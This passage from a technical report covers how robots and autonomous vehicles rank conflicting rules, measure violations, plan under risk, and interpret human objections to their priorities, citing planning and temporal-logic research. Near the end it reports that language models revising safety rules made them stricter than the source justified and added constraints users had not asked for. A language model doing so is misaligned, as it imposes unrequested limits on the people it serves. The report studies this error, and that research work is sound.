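If the ordinary quantifier "for every o" replaced ⟨o⟩, leaving one item behind would count as much as leaving both. When the brackets contain two variables, each pair that breaks the rule counts as one violation. Suppose a sales robot has to show four items to each of three customers. Ignoring one customer then counts as 4 violations and forgetting one item counts as 3, a trade-off the designer may not have intended.

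Signal temporal logic extends linear temporal logic to quantities such as distance and speed, and to intervals measured in seconds. It gives each formula a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it:

- For a condition f ≥ 0, the value is f itself at that moment.
- For "not φ", it is the value of φ with the sign reversed.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two values.
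- For "always φ", it is the smallest value of φ over the interval.
- For "eventually φ", it is the largest.

The one-metre gap rule becomes "always, distance − 1 ≥ 0". If a car measures distances of 1.4, 0.4 and 1.2 metres as it passes, the values of distance − 1 are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2. The robustness is the lowest of these, −0.6, so the violation cost is 0.6.

One reason to score each rule separately is that joining rules with "and" keeps only the lowest of their values. If the designer joins the gap rule to a speed limit, a car that is 10 km/h too fast and 0.6 metres too close scores −10, and it could then halve its gap without changing that score.

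Taking the smallest value over time also means that only the deepest moment of a breach counts. The table compares this measure with two others for a car that records its gap ten times a second. (The trajectories are made up.)

| Shortfall in the gap | Deepest shortfall | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 m for one reading | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B: 0.5 m for ten readings | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
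| C: 0.9 m for one reading | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| D: 0.1 m for ten readings | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Measuring by the deepest shortfall ranks B above A, although B's shortfall lasts ten times as long and is almost as deep. Measuring by the sum ranks C above D, although C passes within ten centimetres of the other vehicle. Most people would probably prefer A to B and D to C, so the measure has to count both depth and duration. Squaring each shortfall before adding ranks both pairs this way. Another option is to write separate rules for depth and duration, but then someone has to rank them.

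When violations are summed over readings, a car that records its gap twice as often gets about twice the total for the same manoeuvre. This doesn't affect a strict ranking, but in a weighted sum it has the same effect as doubling the rule's weight. Multiplying each reading by the time between readings prevents this.

### How much the definition matters

In *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving software, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) chose a measure for each of 19 driving objectives. Their collision rules use kinetic energy, their clearance rules use the largest shortfall, and their lane-keeping rule counts time steps. Their rule about staying on the drivable area first used the area of the car that is off the road. That area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so a car just past the kerb and a car in the middle of a field would get the same score. They therefore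 added the squared distance from the road.

They also tested how much such choices matter by changing the definition of a rule in three ways, keeping the priorities fixed, and using each version to choose between pairs of recorded trajectories. In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the rulebook agreed with human judges. The last column counts the pairs for which a different rule decided the comparison.

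| Change of definition | Accuracy | Preferences changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance: add up the shortfalls instead of taking the deepest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance: sort other vehicles into front, left and right by the car's heading, not its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side of the road: check only the centre of the car, not all of it | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

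The choice between depth and total hardly mattered in this data, possibly because higher-ranked rules often settle the comparison before clearance is considered. Checking only the centre of the car mattered more, because a car with two wheels on the wrong side of the road then no longer counts as breaking the correct-side rule.

The 251 changes in the deciding rule matter most for handling objections. Sorting vehicles by heading changed very few of the choices and slightly improved accuracy, but it often changed the reason for the choice. Many of these changes are probably swaps among the three clearance rules, as when a vehicle once counted as "in front" is now counted as "on the left". A passenger who learns that front clearance decided the manoeuvre, and objects to its rank, may be objecting to a rule that was decisive only because of how the designer sorted the vehicles.

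### From formulas to a plan

A planner uses an automaton to track what a rule still requires. An automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them according to what is true at each step. The automaton for the ban on stealing has two states, "unbroken" and "broken". The automaton for bringing out the watch has "not yet" and "done". Standard software translates formulas into automata.

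The planner then combines the automata with its model of the world. Each state of the combined model consists of a situation in the world plus the current state of every automaton, for example "outside the shop with the glasses, ban unbroken, watch not brought out". An ordinary automaton for an "always" rule never leaves its "broken" state, so it would not register a second theft. Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by freezing the automaton during any step in which the agent suspends the norm. The agent incurs a penalty for that step, and the automaton then continues from the same state.

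The last step is to find the cheapest behaviour. Value iteration does this by calculating a value V for each state, the lowest expected cost from there onwards:

V(state) = minimum over actions of [cost now + 0.99 × expected V(next state)]

In the puddle scenario, V is 0 once the floor is dry. With one step of drying left, it is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. With two steps it is 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and with three it is 1 + 0.99 × 1.99 = 2.9701, the figure given above. The planner repeats the calculation over all states until the values settle, and in each state the robot takes the action that gives the lowest V.

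The combined model grows quickly as norms are added. With ten norms whose automata have two states each, it can have 1,024 times as many states as the world model. The choice of keeping or suspending each norm also multiplies the number of actions by 1,024. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their method takes time and space exponential in the number of norms, and suggest working out which norms are relevant to a situation and leaving out the rest.

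*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) puts the priorities into the formula itself. Its language has one operator for "this, or failing that, the other" and another for "this preference matters more than that one". Suppose a courier robot should deliver by noon, or failing that by evening. Less importantly, it should take the quiet route, or failing that the main road. The formula ranks the four acceptable outcomes and gives them evenly spaced dissatisfaction scores: 0.2 for noon by the quiet route, 0.4 for noon by the main road, 0.6 for evening by the quiet route and 0.8 for evening by the main road. Anything else scores 1. The planner translates the formula into a single automaton whose transitions carry these scores, combines it with the world model, and minimises the expected score.

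If every action has a certain outcome, the combined model is like a road map with a cost on each road, and the planner can use a shortest-path search. For a strict ranking, each road has a list of costs, one for each rule, and the search compares the totals in order of priority. This works when costs add up along the route, but it can fail when a rule counts only the deepest breach. Suppose two routes lead to the same junction. The first has a deepest gap shortfall of 0.3 metres and a lane cost of 5, and the second has a shortfall of 0.5 metres and a lane cost of 1. The search keeps only the first route, because the gap rule ranks higher. But if every road onwards from the junction involves a shortfall of 0.6 metres, both routes tie on the gap rule at 0.6 metres, and the discarded route would have been better because its lane cost is lower. Wongpiromsarn notes that existing planning algorithms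 for rulebooks require costs that add up and, where outcomes are uncertain, expected values. A designer who wants to measure only the deepest breach therefore needs a different algorithm.

### Planning one rule at a time

A planner can also deal with the rules in order of priority. It finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule, discards every plan that violates the rule more than that, then does the same for the next rule with the plans that remain, and so on. For the car passing the parked vehicle, putting the line rule first leaves only the plan of staying in the lane with a gap of 0.4 metres, so the gap rule has no effect. If the designer tolerates up to 0.2 metres over the line, all crossings from 0 to 0.2 metres remain, and the planner uses the gap rule to choose 0.2, which widens the gap to 0.6 metres.

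*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* applies this idea when the planner can discover the risk of a plan only by simulating it. A few numbers describe each plan, and the planner divides their range into boxes and simulates the plan at the centre of each box. It assumes a limit on how fast the risk can change from one plan to another, so each simulation gives a best and a worst case for the other plans in the box. It discards any box whose best case is worse than a plan it has already found, splits the widest remaining box in two, and repeats. Once it finds a plan within a rule's threshold, it stops looking for lower risk on that rule and only separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. When time runs out, it returns its best plan and a bound on how much better another plan could have been.

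In the test, a car merged between two others on a highway. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid collisions, avoid making the car behind brake hard, keep a three-second gap and keep the ride comfortable. The planner's starting plan was acceptable on collisions but exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 metres per second squared. The planner removed that excess in 0.66 milliseconds and reached its final plan within 22 milliseconds. These times exclude the risk evaluations, about 370 per run, each of which simulated many traffic situations. The experiment used samples to estimate the limits on how fast risk can change, with a safety margin, so the bounds hold only if the estimates were high enough.

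Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, solve a single optimisation problem in each planning cycle, with widely separated weights for four priority levels. They describe the result as a bias towards the priorities rather than a strict ranking. They decided against going rule by rule because it would have meant solving several difficult problems per cycle, and because fixing the result of each level makes it harder to start from the previous cycle's solution. Their controller replans ten times a second and typically takes 28 milliseconds to do so.

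To keep the problem small, all the rules on a level share one number per time step. That number must be at least as large as the worst violation among them, and the controller penalizes only that number. The speed limit and the rule about staying near the planned route are on the same level, so as the equations are written, a car already 2 metres per second over the limit can stray 2 metres beyond its permitted distance from the route at no extra penalty. If a passenger objects that the route should matter more than the speed limit, neither rule has a separate weight to raise, so the designer has to rescale one of them or move it to another level.

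### Replanning after an edit

A priority edit doesn't change what any formula means, so the designer can keep all the automata. The combined model also keeps its states and transitions, and only the penalties on the transitions change. The planner has to repeat the minimisation, but it can start from the old values, which saves many rounds of value iteration if they are close to the new ones. With a one per cent discount, each round is guaranteed to remove only one per cent of the remaining error, so making the error a thousand times smaller may take 688 rounds. In the language of Li and colleagues, however, a priority edit changes the formula itself, so the planner has to translate it again.

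If the planner has stored how much each plan violates each rule, before weighting, it can re-rank those plans immediately, without planning again. For example, doubling the weight of the cleaning norm raises the weighted violation for waiting for the puddle to dry from 2.9701 to 5.9402. But re-ranking finds only the best stored plan, and a search under the old priorities may have discarded the plan that is best under the new ones.

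Planning one rule at a time also lets the planner reuse results after a priority change. If the designer swaps the seventh and eighth of ten rules, the results for the first six still hold in the same situation, and the planner can resume from the seventh. Promoting a rule to the top invalidates all the results. Such reuse makes little difference for a car that computes a new plan ten times a second anyway.

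Changing the rule weights after training doesn't change the policy of an agent that learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards and penalties. The old weights determined the penalties during training. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, describe this problem in an earlier method, which required designers to find suitable penalties by trial and error and to retrain the agent after every change of norms.

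In one new method, the agent learns a separate function for each norm that predicts how many violations of that norm will follow from each action, counting later violations less. Another function predicts progress on the agent's task. The agent chooses the action with the best weighted total of these predictions, so a designer can switch a norm off after training by setting its weight to zero and restore it later.

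This is quick, but the predictions depend on what the agent expects to do next. Suppose a delivery robot has learned that turning left leads to two violations, because under the old weights it would then cut across a lawn. If the designer raises the weight of the lawn rule, the robot would no longer take that shortcut, but its stored prediction would still be two violations, so it might needlessly avoid turning left. A small change to the weights may be harmless, but a large one requires more training.

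Neufeld and colleagues prove that separate functions cause no difficulty when every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once. Priorities matter exactly when no such action exists. For those cases, they adapt convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that keeps every combination of values that is optimal under some set of weights. They use it to calculate the penalties that a given ranking requires, so the designer no longer has to guess them.

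### Priorities under risk

When outcomes are uncertain, a strict ranking of rules can make an agent extremely cautious. If the planner compares plans first by their expected violation of the top rule, a tiny reduction in the risk of breaking that rule outweighs any increase in violations of the lower rules.

Wongpiromsarn's example of a car approaching pedestrians on the pavement shows how this happens. The cost of a collision is the square of the impact speed. Slowing down makes pedestrians more likely to step out, because some of them think the car is giving way.

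| What the car does | Chance of a collision | Expected cost | Worst case | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed in mid-lane | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Slows down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its speed, one metre out of lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With expected costs and no tolerance, the collision rule eliminates all but the last two options, and the lane-keeping rule then favours stopping. The car therefore stops beside people who will almost certainly stay on the pavement. It would do the same if the chance of a collision were one in a billion, because an expected cost of 0.000000225 is still more than zero. A passenger who asked the car to put pedestrians first may not have wanted it to stop for every group it passes.

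Weights limit this caution. The vacuum robot's weights are 40,000 for harm to a person and 200 for damage to itself. If broken glass lay on the floor for only one time step, the robot would leave it there as long as the chance of someone walking in was below about 0.5 per cent. Under a strict ranking with human safety first, it would damage itself to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

The scores of Li and colleagues can err in the opposite direction. Suppose the courier robot can take the main road and be certain to arrive by noon, which scores 0.4, or take the quiet route with a 30 per cent chance of not arriving until evening. The quiet route has a lower expected score, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, so the robot takes it. It would accept any chance of lateness below 50 per cent, although the formula makes punctuality the more important preference. Nobody chose this threshold. It results from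 averaging the formula's evenly spaced scores, which only rank the outcomes.

Wongpiromsarn's thresholds, below which a risk counts as zero, can prevent the extreme caution of a strict ranking. If ρ is the risk of breaking a rule and γ is the rule's threshold, the cost that enters the ranking is

max(ρ − γ, 0)

The designer also chooses whether to measure the risk for each rule by the expected cost, the worst-case cost, the cost that outcomes stay within with a given probability (value at risk), or the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes (conditional value at risk). The tolerance of 0.1 per cent described earlier is value at risk at 99.9 per cent with a threshold of zero. With this measure, the car keeps its speed however fast the impact would be, because value at risk does not account for how severe outcomes are beyond its cut-off.

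Changing the measure can reverse a comparison even when the priorities stay the same. Slowing down gently has a higher expected collision cost than keeping speed (1.75 against 0.225) but a lower worst-case cost (175 against 225). If the planner uses the worst case with a threshold of 200, slowing down gently becomes the best of the four options, because its collision risk is acceptable, it stays in lane and it holds up traffic less than stopping.

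Thresholds can also keep the planner from ranking one trajectory above another. Wongpiromsarn proves that if any trajectories are within every threshold, all of them are optimal and no others are. A designer who wants the planner to keep improving the ride should therefore set the threshold for the lowest-priority rule to zero. In the highway-merging test, the threshold for comfort was zero.

### Duties that follow a violation

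Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only after an agent has broken another rule. For instance, a robot that has left a shop with unpaid goods ought to take them back. Neufeld and colleagues point out that linear temporal logic has no formula for "it is obligatory that", because its formulas only describe what happens. They also note that Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, which can resolve conflicts between norms, does not address these duties.

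Their solution is to describe the violation and penalise it. For the duty to return goods, the violation would be taking something without paying and not bringing it back before the shop closes. Rewarding the robot for returning stolen goods would be a mistake, since it could steal something just to return it.

A minimum-violation planner can treat the duty to return stolen goods as one more rule with its own penalty, but changing the priorities can then produce a strange plan. Suppose the owner persuades the designer to rank the errand above the ban on stealing, and the robot keeps acting after it leaves the shop. The errand requires the robot to leave at some point while holding each wanted item. The minimum-violation plan is now to buy the glasses, walk out with them and the unpaid watch, and then take the watch back. This satisfies the errand's formula and the duty to return stolen goods,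 with one theft as the only violation, but the owner still has only the glasses. If the designer rewrites the errand so that the owner has to end up with both items, it conflicts with the duty to return the watch, and someone has to rank those two rules as well.

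## Working out what the objection means

Before ranking the errand above the ban on stealing, the designer should find out whether the shopping robot's owner was complaining about priorities, because an objection can mean many other things. The vacuum robot, for example, interrupted a phone call to warn someone about broken glass. If that person says, "You should have vacuumed it up instead," they could be making any of at least five different complaints, and only one of them is a reason to change the general order of the rules.

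### Five kinds of objection

The table gives a made-up follow-up remark for each kind of complaint.

| What the person adds | What went wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "It was a plastic cup. It wouldn't have hurt you." | A wrong fact | The robot's model of the world |
| "You rolled in with your camera on during a private call." | A missing rule | Add a rule about privacy |
| "You shouted. A quiet word would have been different." | A badly measured violation | Make loud interruptions cost more |
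| "Not while I'm talking to the emergency services." | A missing exception | Add a condition to the rule |
| "I'd always rather you got scratched than disturbed me." | A wrong priority | The ranks or weights |

Suppose the designer responds to the remark about the plastic cup by raising the weight on interruptions from 5 to 127. With that weight, the robot would have vacuumed up the cup, as the person wanted. But it would still classify plastic as glass, and from then on it would damage itself on real glass whenever a warning meant interrupting someone.

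The person can also be the one with the wrong fact. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for this case. It suggests changes to the person's model of the world and the task so that the system's plan is also the best one under that model. Here it would point out that the cup was made of glass. If the person is right about the cup, the robot's model needs correcting instead.

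Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, say that questions about plans arise either because the person and the planner have different models or because one of them has reasoned imperfectly about the problem. A model here includes the available actions, the goal, the constraints and the preferences. They also cite Smith's 2012 argument that in mission planning the difference often lies in the preferences, so a designer shouldn't assume that real complaints about priorities are rare.

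### The two-list test

Comparing violation costs can rule out some of these readings. Let x be the plan the robot carried out and y the plan the person wanted. The designer calculates the violation cost of each plan on every rule, then lists the gains and the losses. The gains are the rules on which y has a lower violation cost than x, and the losses are the rules on which y has a higher one.

If y has no gains over x, no reordering can justify y, because x is at least as good under every ranking and every set of weights. This applies to the passenger who preferred the longer of two detours and to an owner who wanted the watch rather than the glasses. Such a person either cares about something that no rule measures or disagrees with the costs.

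If there are gains but no losses, y is better under every ranking, and the planner should have chosen it already. Either the search missed y, or y was not possible in the robot's model. Changing the priorities would not fix either problem. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) makes a similar distinction for two learned agents that choose different actions. It attributes the disagreement to preference only if both agents rate the situation about equally, end up about equally well off by their own standards, and have high confidence in their choices. Otherwise, the agents may differ in ability.

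If there are both gains and losses, some other ordering could justify y. What it has to look like depends on how the robot stores its priorities:

- Under a strict ranking, some gain must outrank every loss.
- In a rulebook, every loss must have some gain ranked above it, but different losses can have different gains above them.
- With weights, the objection becomes one linear inequality, in which each gain contributes a positive term and each loss a negative one:

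w₁(r₁(x) − r₁(y)) + w₂(r₂(x) − r₂(y)) + … > 0

Linguists use this condition in Optimality Theory, which describes a grammar as a strict ranking of constraints that can conflict. Alan Prince calls it the elementary ranking condition and notes that it is exactly what one learns from comparing two candidates. A designer may hope to learn more, but if there are three gains, the condition doesn't determine which of them has to outrank the losses.

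The phone call example uses three rules. The fourth rule, about harm to humans, has no effect because nobody comes to harm under either plan. The costs below are unweighted and calculated from the totals that Kasenberg and Scheutz give.

| Norm | Weight | x: warn, then leave the glass | y: vacuum up the glass | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 1 | 100 | 0 | y |
| Do not interrupt people | 5 | 0.79 | 0 | y |
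| Do not get damaged | 200 | 0 | 1 | x |

The gains are clean rooms and fewer interruptions, and the only loss is damage to the robot. Under a strict ranking, y beats x if either of the gains outranks the loss. With weights, the condition is

100 × w(clean) + 0.79 × w(interrupt) > w(damage)

The present weights don't satisfy this condition. If the designer changes only one weight, they can raise the interruption weight above the threshold of about 126 given earlier, raise the cleaning weight from 1 to just under 2, or lower the damage weight below about 104. If the person was complaining about the interruption, the interruption weight would have to be 25 times as large, while a change by a factor of about two would be enough for either of the other weights, which belong to rules the person didn't mention.

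Even if y beats x, the robot may not choose y, because a third plan can beat both. Suppose the person says, "You should have left the glass where it was and left me alone." Compared with the warning, that plan does better on interruptions but worse on harm to humans, because someone may walk in. The floor stays dirty either way. Leaving the glass beats the warning only if the interruption weight is above about 6,300, but at any weight above 126 the robot vacuums up the glass.

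Ignoring the glass therefore has to beat vacuuming too, and its only advantage over vacuuming is less damage to the robot. Under a strict ranking, the robot would ignore the glass only if the norms against interrupting people and against damage to the robot both outranked the norm against harm to humans. Few people would agree to that ranking once they saw it written out. The person on the phone probably didn't know that anyone might walk in, so the complaint is about facts.

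### What the test leaves open

The two lists can rule out that an objection is about priorities, but they can't confirm it. In the plastic cup case, the robot's figures include both gains and losses, so changing the weights looks reasonable even though the real problem is a factual mistake.

The designer can separate the remaining kinds of objection by first showing the person a list of the rule violations predicted for each plan, with a figure for how serious each one is. If the person says that a listed violation would not have happened, one of the robot's facts is wrong. If they agree that it would have happened but not that it was so bad, the fault is in the measurement. If they accept the figures, the designer can ask about a few variations, such as a different caller or time of day. A person whose answer stays the same wants a new priority, while one whose answer changes wants an exception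 or has in mind a rule that the robot lacks.

A robot can also look for signs of a missing rule by itself. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup. A person keeps pushing the arm down because they want the cup close to the table, but none of the objectives the robot can learn involves distance to the table. Most learning methods would pick the available objective that best fits the pushes, even though none fits well.

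Bobu and colleagues instead estimate a number β along with the weights. In their model, the probability of a correction is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the weights under consideration. A β of zero means the person's corrections look random, and a large β means they look nearly optimal. If β is low for every set of weights, none of them explains the correction well, and the person probably cares about something the robot's objectives leave out.

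This is a more forgiving version of the no-gains case, because it allows for people who push the arm clumsily. It can also miss the problem because, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a correction may fit one of the robot's objectives fairly well even when the person wants something outside them. It then takes many more corrections before no single objective fits them all. Detecting that a rule is missing also doesn't identify the rule. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a method that learns less from corrections that don't fit its objectives, and warns that one correction is very little data compared with the number of things that might be missing.

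Exceptions and bad measurements are easier to see across many judgments. When Chang and colleagues compared their driving rulebook with human judges, rulebooks made for particular kinds of scenario agreed with the judges more often than a single general rulebook. They also had to tune the parameters of individual rules because, for example, requiring a larger clearance makes a violation more likely. A passenger's objection may therefore apply only to one kind of road, or may disappear with a different clearance threshold.

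Some objections reflect differences between people rather than a fault in the rulebook. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the roughly 20 per cent disagreement with their rulebook to such differences. In the data they used, the median judge agreed with the combined preference of all the judges only about 84 per cent of the time.

### When the person names no alternative

The test needs a y, and people often don't supply one. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. About 90 per cent were contrastive, meaning they asked why the planner had done one thing rather than another. But in the most common form, with 75 questions, participants asked only why the plan included some action rather than leaving it out. "Why did you interrupt me?" is a question of this kind.

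They solve this by turning the question into a constraint, adding it to the planning problem and planning again. This produces the best plan that avoids whatever the person questioned. The person can then compare it with the original and add further constraints. In the phone call example, if the constraint is "no interruption", the new plan is to vacuum up the glass, because the current weights penalize ignoring the glass far more heavily.

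This gives the designer a definite y, but the current priorities helped select it, and the person may be disputing those priorities. The person who wanted the robot to leave the glass alone would see a plan they never had in mind. The designer should therefore ask whether the constructed plan is the one the person wanted before drawing any conclusion from the lists.

A physical correction supplies y directly, but it leaves the person's reason ambiguous. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who nudges the steering wheel near a construction zone. The same movement could mean that the driver wants to avoid the traffic cones, change lanes or stay close to some puddles.

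### A robot that answers "why" and "suppose"

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a dialogue system they built around the shopping robot. The owner can ask in ordinary English what rules the robot follows, what it did and which rules it broke. The owner can also ask why, propose a hypothetical change to the rules and then apply it.

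To answer a "why" question, the system looks for a counterfactual trajectory, a plan that the robot did not carry out and in which the thing the owner asked about is different. There are four possible results, which Kasenberg and colleagues set out in their paper on justifications:

- The question may rest on a mistake. An owner who asks why the robot didn't buy anything learns that it bought the glasses.
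- The alternative may be impossible, as buying both items was.
- The alternative may be just as good. The robot could have bought the watch instead of the glasses without breaking a more important rule.
- The alternative may be worse. Asked why it didn't leave with everything, the robot replies that this would have broken more important rules.

In the last case, the owner can ask how the robot would have done it, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The answers describe a trip in which the robot picks up the watch and the glasses, pays only for the watch and leaves, which is worse than leaving without the watch. The errand goes on the list of gains and the ban on stealing on the list of losses, so an owner who still objects has either asked for theft or misunderstood something.

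The system assumes that the robot acted optimally under its own rules, so it never checks whether the alternative, y, would have been better under those rules. If an owner notices a planning error, where y has gains and no losses, the system can't explain it correctly.

Questions that start with "suppose" or "let's say" change the rules hypothetically. If the owner says to suppose that the robot didn't have to leave the shop with everything, the system plans again without that errand and reports that the robot would simply have left, breaking no rules. The command "make it so" then removes the errand for real, but doesn't make the robot carry out the hypothetical trip.

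The owner can also edit the norms directly. "You must", "you should" and "you have to" add a requirement, while "you mustn't" and similar phrases add a prohibition. "You don't have to" removes a requirement and "you may" removes a prohibition. To remove a norm, the owner has to specify it exactly.

The system can interpret only a small part of the robot's rule language. A norm can start with "for every" or "for some", followed by a single "always" or "eventually". A list of conditions joined by "and" comes next. Each condition is about at most one object, and the owner can negate any condition or the whole list. The ban on stealing fits this pattern, but "Whenever you pick something up, pay for it later" doesn't, because it needs an "eventually" inside an "always".

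"The errand should come before the ban on stealing" doesn't fit either, since it compares two norms instead of describing what the robot should do. An owner who thinks the priorities are wrong can only add and remove norms, and the system assumes every new norm takes priority over the existing ones. This could be dangerous if the owner is merely annoyed and says, "You must leave the store while holding everything." The robot already has that norm at the lowest priority level. If the system adds it again as a new norm, it goes above the ban on stealing, and the best plan is to buy one item and steal the other.

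Kasenberg and colleagues recognise that the assumption is too simple. As future work, they suggest that the robot could show how it would behave with the new norm at different priorities and ask which behaviour is best. In the shop, the owner would choose between a trip with one honest purchase and a trip with a theft, which is probably easier than answering an abstract question about priorities.

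### Whether explanations reveal a difference in priorities

Kasenberg and colleagues tested their explanations with 89 participants recruited online. Each person read five transcripts of conversations with the shopping robot and rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it made decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way.

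Each participant saw one of three versions. The first was the system's real output. The second used vague answers written by the researchers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The third had the same content as the real output but inserted the logical formulas into the sentences almost word for word.

The real output scored significantly higher than the other two on intelligibility and on understanding the robot's decisions. On trust, it beat the version with formulas, but its advantage over the vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). The study didn't test priority edits, and no participant objected to a ranking. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the robot, which may differ from how well they could predict its behavior or spot a priority they disagreed with.

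*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) came closer to testing that. In its experiment, a robot had to cross a building while keeping down its travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. Each participant received a price list, such as one dollar for each second of travel, and had to treat it as their own preference. The robot then proposed a route, which it had planned with the same prices in half of the scenarios and with different prices in the other half. The participants judged whether the route was the best available by the prices they had been given.

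All participants saw the route and its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw explanations. For each objective that another route could improve, the planner found such a route. The robot then reported how much better that objective would be, how much worse the others would be, and that it had judged the improvement not worth making the others worse.

Among 99 participants who passed the checks, explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. The probability of a correct answer rose by a smaller factor. The table gives probabilities for a typical participant and question, calculated for this report from the published regression coefficients.

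| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's priorities match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Robot's priorities differ | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people noticed a difference between a robot's priorities and their own less than half the time, which is slightly worse than guessing. They were about equally confident whether or not the priorities matched. Even with explanations, they missed about a quarter of the differences. A designer therefore can't assume that people who don't object agree with the robot's priorities, because they may not have noticed a difference.

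The experiment's main weakness is that it assigned participants their preferences. Participants could calculate the cost of each route, which nobody can do with a vague feeling that a robot should be less intrusive. The results show that explanations help people apply known priorities to a plan, but not whether explanations help people discover their own priorities.

Another approach is to explain which wishes conflict. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) built a tool that answers questions such as "Why does the plan not satisfy p?" by showing how p depends on other properties of the plan. Their first user study indicated that these explanations were useful to people refining a plan step by step.

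*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further. In its running example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the match and the cooking both take up the evening. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, they learn that they would have to skip the match. This kind of answer helps someone who objects that a rule should have come first, because it shows what they would have to give up.

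The researchers compared two ways of asking such questions. Of 131 participants, 65 chose from a fixed set of questions and got template answers, while 66 could write freely to a language model or pick a question it suggested. Everyone had 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals, each with an assigned value. There were 224 minimal conflicts among the goals. People rated the language model as significantly more helpful, but it didn't significantly improve their plans, which scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27, compared with 20.5 for the template group.

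About 62 per cent of the questions in the language-model group came from the suggestions, which the researchers had added because people in a pilot study often had trouble formulating questions. People may have the same trouble with an objection system that waits for a well-formed complaint.

### Language models as translators

A person or a program has to turn an objection in ordinary language into a formula, an exception or a new weight. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), language models are now the most common way to translate ordinary language into temporal logic, and they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

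Language models still make mistakes on the first attempt. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, tested seven models on 500 expert-written requirements for driving, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best models translated about 89 per cent correctly into signal temporal logic, and a newer generation of models did no better. Ye and Yin argue that part of the problem is the input, because a sentence may leave out a threshold, a deadline or the condition that triggers a rule, which a translator cannot recover.

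Their remedy is to translate the formula back into plain language and let the user correct it. In one example, the user asks for a projector blind to remain closed for five minutes. The model writes "eventually" instead of "always", so the formula translates back as the blind being closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The user can see the mistake without knowing any logic, and one correction fixes it. With up to ten rounds of correction, the four strongest models reached 98.0 to 99.2 per cent. Just telling a model that it was wrong and should try again helped much less.

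Another language model played the user and judged the results in that experiment, but two further checks support its findings. Experts confirmed that 629 of 634 accepted formulas were correct. In 280 sessions with real users, the users accepted a formula in 92.5 to 100 per cent of cases with the four strongest models.

Weaker models could get stuck. One with three billion parameters received four requirements for a delivery robot. It repaired the first by the fourth round, then repeated the same incomplete formula until the rounds ran out, although the user kept pointing out what was missing. In such cases, a system needs a way to leave an objection unresolved rather than apply only the part it has understood.

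*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models often reversed the if-then in one requirement, a mistake that is especially relevant to complaints. If someone says, "When I'm on the phone, stay out of the room," the reversed rule is that whenever the robot stays out, the person must be on the phone. To follow that rule, the robot would have to enter the room as soon as the call ended.

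*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that models revising safety rules tend to make them stricter than the source material justifies. In one example, a model changed a rule that a quantity must be above 0 to say that it must be between 0 and 8. Similar additions occurred in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), where people asked for changes to robot plans. They rated 4 of 24 changes as only partly satisfying because the model had left out part of the request or added something they hadn't asked for.

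More structured questions can reduce such errors. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a planning tool in which a language model sorts a user's constraints into six categories, such as order, fixed times and conditions. The model fills in a template for each and shows the result in plain language for the user to check. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, ask what kind of mistake the person sees: something unwanted, something missing, a wrong order, an unfinished task, or something that happens too often or too rarely. Their learner then shows examples of behaviour that some of the remaining candidate formulas allow and others rule out, and the person accepts or rejects each example.

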